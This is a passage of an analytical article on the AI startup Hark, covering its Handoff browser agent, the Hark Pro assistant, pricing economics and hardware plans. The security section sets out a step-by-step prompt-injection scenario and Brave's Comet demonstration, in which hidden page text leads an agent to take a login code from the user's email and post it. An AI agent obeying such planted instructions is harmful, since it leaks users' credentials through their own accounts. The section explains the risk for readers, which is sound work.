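Mehta reported in August that Handoff used a post-trained model and that Hark planned to begin pre-training later in the year. If Hark hadn't started pre-training, the model it post-trained must have come from somebody else. (Hark could have pre-trained a small one as an experiment without counting it, but a small experiment would be an unlikely basis for a score of 97.7%.)

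VentureBeat noted that Hark hadn't named the base model or the data it used for post-training. The launch of Hark Pro in October didn't clarify either. 何 reports only that the assistant's model was specially trained for computer tasks. As of early December 2026, Hark does not appear to have announced a model that it pre-trained itself. It may have started training one without saying so, since a large training run can take months and companies often wait for the results.

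Hark most likely started from an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. A speaker in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, names Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, Nemotron and Inkling as strong candidates for post-training. Inkling is an unlikely choice because it came out only weeks before Handoff. Hark uses Nemotron training data, but it could do that without starting from a Nemotron model. Hark could also have licensed a model privately.

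If Hark named the base model, customers and investors could check its license, since some open-weight licenses restrict commercial use. They would also know whether it came from a Chinese company, as Kimi and GLM do, which could put off some American businesses even if Hark runs the model on its own servers. Anyone could then run the original model on the same 300 tasks to see how much Hark had added. Hark's post-training would be a real achievement if the original scored 60%, but a much smaller contribution if it already scored 93%.

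### What this means for vertical integration

In March, Hark said it was "committed to building next-generation pretrained models", which it can still do. In May, it said it was building all the parts "together from the start". That doesn't fit Handoff well, because Hark began the agent with one of the most important parts already made.

As far as is known, Hark itself did the post-training, wrote the software that connects the model to the browser, set up the virtual computers and designed the interface. With an open-weight model, it also has its own copy, so the original developer can't suddenly raise the price or switch it off. That gives Hark more control than a startup has when it pays OpenAI or Anthropic for every request.

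But Hark had no say in the base model's design or in most of what it learned. If Hark wants a better base, it has to make its own or wait for somebody else to release one. Its rivals can download the same model, too. The startup Yutori finished one task behind Hark on the leaderboard, so a high score on this test doesn't take the resources of a giant lab. Wong complained that thousands of startups were selling "the same AI soup" and was more interested in Hark's hardware.

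This also matters for the price investors paid, which was very high even for a company that builds foundation models. It isn't yet clear from what Hark has released that it builds them.

### The case for starting with post-training

Mehta says Hark chose this order so it can improve its data, training systems and methods more quickly. This makes sense because a large pre-training run ties up expensive chips for a long time, and a mistake in the data may only show up near the end. Post-training runs are usually much shorter, so a new team can try something, see how the agent fails and try again. By the time Hark pays for pre-training, it should have a better idea of what the base model lacks.

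The Sequoia Capital speaker adds that post-training somebody else's model used to be a poor investment, because the next pre-trained model would soon do the same thing anyway. Open-weight models have since become strong enough that a company can train one to match the best models on a specific task, though perhaps not in general. Browsing the web is a fairly specific task. Starting with somebody else's model also let Hark release a preview of its assistant within about five months of its public debut in March, and the product within seven.

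OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work on computer-use agents, and their next general models may still match Handoff at browsing without any special effort by those companies. Hark would then have to compete on price, design and its knowledge of the user.

Handoff's success also makes it harder to argue that Hark needs to spend a large part of its money on pre-training. If Adcock is right that the leading labs' models rely too heavily on text, that would be a good reason to pre-train a different kind of model. But Handoff, which has to understand what is on a screen and act on it, reached 97.7% using a base model that Hark almost certainly didn't make.

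Hark could answer that web browsing is the easy part. Online-Mind2Web doesn't measure fast speech on a small device, which may need a model designed for it from the start. Hark could best support this argument by pre-training such a model and showing that it beats an open-weight model with the same post-training.

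## Whether people will use Hark's assistant and devices

Hark Pro came out on 6 October 2026 for the web, iPhones and Android phones. In an August press release reposted by the trading platform Webull, Hark had promised to open Handoff to the public "later this summer". If summer ends at the September equinox, Hark was about two weeks late, a short delay for a new product. Hark does not appear to have said since then how many people use or pay for the assistant.

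### What Hark Pro does

Chowdhury presented Hark Pro to Wong as a graphical user interface for AI. He compared today's chatbots to the command lines of early computers, where people typed instructions. He described the goal as "to build the mouse", and wants Hark to make AI friendlier, as the original Macintosh did with desktop computing.

The analogy slightly overstates how hard chatbots are to use. Command lines were hard because people had to memorize exact commands, while a chatbot accepts ordinary sentences. But like a command line, an empty text box gives no hint of what to ask for. Hark Pro is meant to fix this by making suggestions.

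Its home screen still has a text box, which Hark calls the composer, in front of a calming picture such as clouds or a sunset. Most of what is new sits on the left:

- Cards suggest actions. Once a user has connected their email and other services, a card might offer to check them in for a flight, upload receipts to the expenses service Ramp, or remind them that a colleague is waiting for an approval.
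- Panels show information chosen for the user, based on what the assistant's memory has learned about their habits, likes and dislikes.

When a user types in an errand, Handoff carries it out on a cloud computer.

Wong had seen similar suggestions from Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri AI, Samsung's Galaxy AI and a defunct app called Poppy. He thought Hark's version felt more like an operating system and that its stacked cards looked like something Apple would design. That reflects well on Chowdhury, but rivals can copy a layout fairly easily.

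More ambitiously, Hark claims the assistant can plan ahead. In the company's example, a user asks for a cinema ticket. Hark Pro buys it, looks into parking, offers to reserve a space at the nearest garage and later sends the QR code for the entrance, timing each message for when the user needs it. To do this well, the assistant has to guess that the user is driving and keep track of the plan for hours, and Wong couldn't confirm that it worked.

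A Mac version followed in late October. Vargas (2026) reported in *Hark's free AI assistant arrives on Mac to tackle the errands* that it also runs errands on a cloud computer. So Handoff probably doesn't take over the user's machine, although one account of the October launch suggested that it does. Users can keep working while it shops, but it presumably can't reach files stored only on their Mac unless they share them.

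Perplexity, an AI search company, has a competing Mac assistant called Personal Computer. According to Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users*, it can use local files and other apps but does most of its work in the cloud. Perplexity says users can check and reverse what the assistant does, though some actions, such as ordering a meal that has already been delivered, seem hard to reverse.

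### The slow sandwich

In a demo for Wong, Chowdhury asked Hark Pro to order him a Filet-O-Fish for dinner from McDonald's through DoorDash. Handoff spent several minutes clicking through the website and verifying payment, then left Chowdhury to confirm the purchase. Wong pointed out that ordering in the DoorDash app would have been faster. Chowdhury answered that agents let people choose how to spend their time, and that he was using his to talk to Wong.

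This is a reasonable answer, because an agent can be slow and still save its user some effort. But ordering a sandwich through an agent saves little effort, and one wrong order can cancel the savings from many correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hark Pro saves a minute of attention each time it gets an order right, and that sorting out a wrong order takes 15 minutes. If it fails once in 43 orders, as Handoff did on its benchmark, the user gains a bit over half a minute per order on average. If it fails once in ten, the user loses about half a minute per order. Someone who watches the agent to check its work saves no effort.

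Longer errands suit an agent much better. Chowdhury gave the example of finding a nearby dentist who takes the right insurance, has good ratings and offers appointments before work. Hark can open several browsers at once, check the dentists' websites and narrow down the list. Wong agreed that this would be useful. It could easily save half an hour, so an occasional failure would matter less.

People rarely need a new dentist, though. An assistant that is only worth using for tedious research might save someone a few hours a year, which is a weak reason to pay $20 every month. The cards could help because they handle small jobs that come up all the time. But people would learn to ignore the whole panel if it showed them a few useless suggestions a day.

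Wong was giving Hark the benefit of the doubt until he could connect his own account and try the assistant properly. His article describes the product well, but it isn't a test, because Chowdhury chose the errands and ran the demo.

### Few people shop with agents so far

The best public evidence of demand concerns other companies' agents. Many AI assistants pay for things through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that agents placed $20 million of orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total during the same period in 2025. If its total was similar this year, agents accounted for about one dollar in every 2,000.

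The figure leaves out a lot. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that Link powered about 200 agents, but that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't yet using it for their own agents' purchases. The figure also excludes any agent that pays with a card already saved on a shop's website, as Handoff may.

Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, defended the result by saying that this is "a three-month-old technology" and that people who try it seem to come back. If so, that is more encouraging than the $20 million total, because a product people keep using can grow from a small base. Brian Stempeck, co-founder of a startup that tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Another marketing executive said shopping is "not really a problem to be solved", since many people enjoy it.

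That last objection applies less to Hark than to a pure shopping agent, because Handoff also does chores that hardly anyone enjoys, such as uploading receipts. But Hark's own examples of what Handoff can do include food, flights and price comparison, so weak demand for automated buying would still hurt the company.

Hark also has to get noticed. Konrad observed that a new assistant seems to launch every week. Yang names Instinct and Meta's Muse as assistants starting to gain traction in shopping in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*. Muse is free, and Meta can advertise it to the billions of people who already use its apps.

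### What subscriptions would have to pay for

Hark Pro is free up to a limit. A $20 monthly plan allows twice as much usage, and a $100 monthly plan allows ten times as much. If investors value Hark at ten times its annual revenue, it needs $600 million in revenue a year to be worth $6 billion. That would take 2.5 million people paying $20 a month, or 500,000 paying $100.

A successful AI product can attract millions of subscribers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid for it, or about 40 million people. But if 5% of Hark's users paid, it would need 50 million users to get 2.5 million subscribers, and each subscriber would have to cover the costs of 19 free users.

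This table shows how much a free user could cost per month before free users consumed all the revenue from $20 subscriptions:

| Share of users who pay | Free users per subscriber | Monthly cost per free user that uses up the $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | $0.41 |
| 5% | 19 | $1.05 |
| 10% | 9 | $2.22 |
| 20% | 4 | $5.00 |

Hark hasn't published its cost per user, but the cost of the cloud computer can be roughly estimated. If a free user requests 20 errands a month and each takes five minutes, the computer runs for less than two hours. Small virtual machines rent for around five cents an hour, so the computer itself would cost less than a dime per user each month.

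The AI model costs more because it has to examine each page before it acts. If an errand takes 40 steps and each step uses 5,000 tokens, it uses 200,000 tokens in total. At an assumed price of $2.50 per million tokens, that is 50 cents per errand, or $10 a month for all 20 errands. In August, Hark advertised a price one-tenth of a rival's. If the rival charges $2.50 and Hark's price covers its costs, the monthly cost falls to about $1.

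So Hark's claim about price matters a great deal. At $10 per free user, the free version would be ruinous. At $1, with 5% of users paying, subscriptions would just about cover the free users and leave almost nothing for subscribers' own errands, salaries or devices. Many free users will run far fewer than 20 errands, which lowers the cost, but the assistant also has to read their email to produce its cards, and that costs money even in months when they ask for nothing.

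Meta hopes to cover the cost of Muse by taking a fee when its agents buy something, according to Landymore. Hark could do the same. A 3% fee on a $30 dinner is 90 cents, more than the errand would cost to run even at the higher token price. But 3% of the agent orders that Link handled over the Black Friday weekend is only $600,000, which many companies would have had to share. Fees also give an assistant's maker a reason to favor shops that pay fees. Subscriptions avoid that conflict, so they suit a company that wants people to trust it with their personal lives.

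### What users have to hand over

Hark Pro needs access to a user's email to suggest useful cards, to their accounts to run errands on most websites, and to a means of payment to buy anything. Its memory also records their habits and preferences. Most people already trust some company with each of these, but Hark's users would be trusting one young company with all of them, and its software can act on that information.

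The most serious security risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an AI system in material that it will read. An attack on a browser agent could work like this:

1. A user asks the agent to compare hotel prices.
2. One of the pages contains text in white letters on a white background. It tells any AI agent to open the user's email, find a login code and paste it into a form.
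3. The model receives this text along with the user's request, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to obey.
4. If it obeys the page, it acts through the user's own accounts, so the email service sees nothing unusual.

Researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated a version of this in August 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. It looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from their inbox and posted both as a reply, where an attacker could read them.

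The programmer Simon Willison has argued that an agent is especially dangerous if it can read private data, see content written by strangers and send information out. Hark Pro does all three by design. Removing any one of these abilities would make the assistant safer but would also stop it from doing much of what Hark advertises.

Running errands on a cloud computer makes it harder for a malicious page to reach the files on the user's laptop, but it doesn't protect the accounts that Handoff has signed in to. Asking for confirmation before a purchase, as Hark Pro did in Wong's demo, should also catch a strange order if the user reads the request, though people who approve several a day may stop reading them. Confirming purchases also wouldn't stop an attacker who only wants a login code.

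Hark may well have other defenses, but it does not appear to have published a test of how often Handoff resists such attacks. It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. Landymore cites a November TechCrunch report that more banks are telling customers who use AI agents that the bank won't cover any resulting losses, even those from a hack.

Users also face milder risks than attacks. Hark advertises that Handoff can message and recruit candidates on LinkedIn, but LinkedIn's user agreement forbids automated messaging, so a recruiter who relied on the feature could lose their account.

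Hark told Wong that it would never sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and that users can delete their data at any time. These are good promises, and the ban on sharing with advertisers rules out an obvious way for Hark to make money from its free version. But they don't settle whether Hark may train models on the contents of people's inboxes, which of its staff can see those contents, or what happens to them if another company buys Hark. They also do little for people who write to Hark's users and haven't agreed to let an AI company store what they say, such as news of an illness.

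Vargas advises users to look closely at account permissions and at restrictions on memory in some regions. Data-protection law is a likely reason for these restrictions. OpenAI also left Europe out when it first released ChatGPT's memory widely in 2024. The restrictions matter for Hark because the panels depend on what the assistant remembers, and without memory Hark Pro is much closer to an ordinary web agent.

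### Why the AI Pin and the r1 failed

Hark still plans to sell devices, but the two best-known attempts at a new kind of AI gadget both went badly. Humane, a startup led by former Apple employees, began selling its AI Pin in April 2024 for $699, plus a required $24 monthly subscription. The pin was a badge with a camera, a microphone and a laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong. They also complained that it overheated, its battery ran down quickly and its projection was barely readable in sunlight.

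By that summer, customers were returning pins faster than Humane was selling them, according to The Verge. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025. The pins relied on Humane's servers, so nearly all their features stopped working at the end of the month. Buyers of Hark's devices will run a similar risk if the devices depend on Hark's data centers.

The Rabbit r1, a $199 handheld gadget released around the same time, was closer to what Hark is attempting. Rabbit promised an AI that would operate apps for the user. At launch it worked with only four services, including DoorDash, and reviewers found even those unreliable. People then discovered that they could run the r1's software as an app on an Android phone, so it was unclear why anyone needed the device.

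Hark's defenders argue that these gadgets arrived before the models were good enough, and they are at least half right. Handoff can now do the kind of errand that the r1 kept getting wrong. But reviewers also complained that a phone did the same job faster, and Wong said the same about the Filet-O-Fish more than two years later. Better models will make agents quicker, including the ones on people's phones.

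Meta's smart glasses have fared much better. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that makes them with Meta, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. A likely reason is that they still work as sunglasses, headphones and a camera when the AI gets something wrong, whereas the AI Pin had little use when its AI failed. The glasses also work alongside a phone instead of replacing it. They have sold well even though, as My AI News notes, the problem of bystanders' privacy remains unsolved.

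### Hark's devices and their rivals

In its August release, Hark said that its first hardware product was in development, but it has given no details since.

Hark's competition is growing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was working on a screenless device that could appear in early 2027, and perhaps also on a smart speaker, a smart lamp and wearables. eWeek's *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices* lists Apple, Meta and Google as also planning AI hardware. Two pairs of smart glasses appeared at a trade show in June. Wong (2026), in *The Best Gadgets of June 2026*, thought Snap's would "make you look like an absolute dweeb" but the pair from Google and Xreal looked promising.

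The assistants built into phones may be a bigger threat than any of these. The Next Web remarked in May that even Apple had spent the past year trying to work out its on-device AI, but in June Apple showed a new Siri AI, with the software due in the fall. A phone maker's assistant comes with the phone, so the phone's owner doesn't have to find it, install it or trust another company with their email. Apple and Google can also give their own assistants deeper access to a phone than they allow Hark's app.

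Hark has two advantages, though neither requires a new device. Its assistant works on iPhones, Android phones, Macs and the web, so someone with an Android phone and a Mac could use the same memory on both. Handoff runs in the cloud and uses ordinary websites, so it doesn't need Apple's permission to order from a shop.

The better Hark Pro works on a phone, the less reason its users have to buy a separate device for it, but if it works poorly there, they are unlikely to buy Hark's hardware in the hope that it will improve. Hark therefore needs a device that does something a phone can't do well. The best candidate in its plans so far is an assistant that listens and watches throughout the day, though this is also the feature most likely to bother people nearby.
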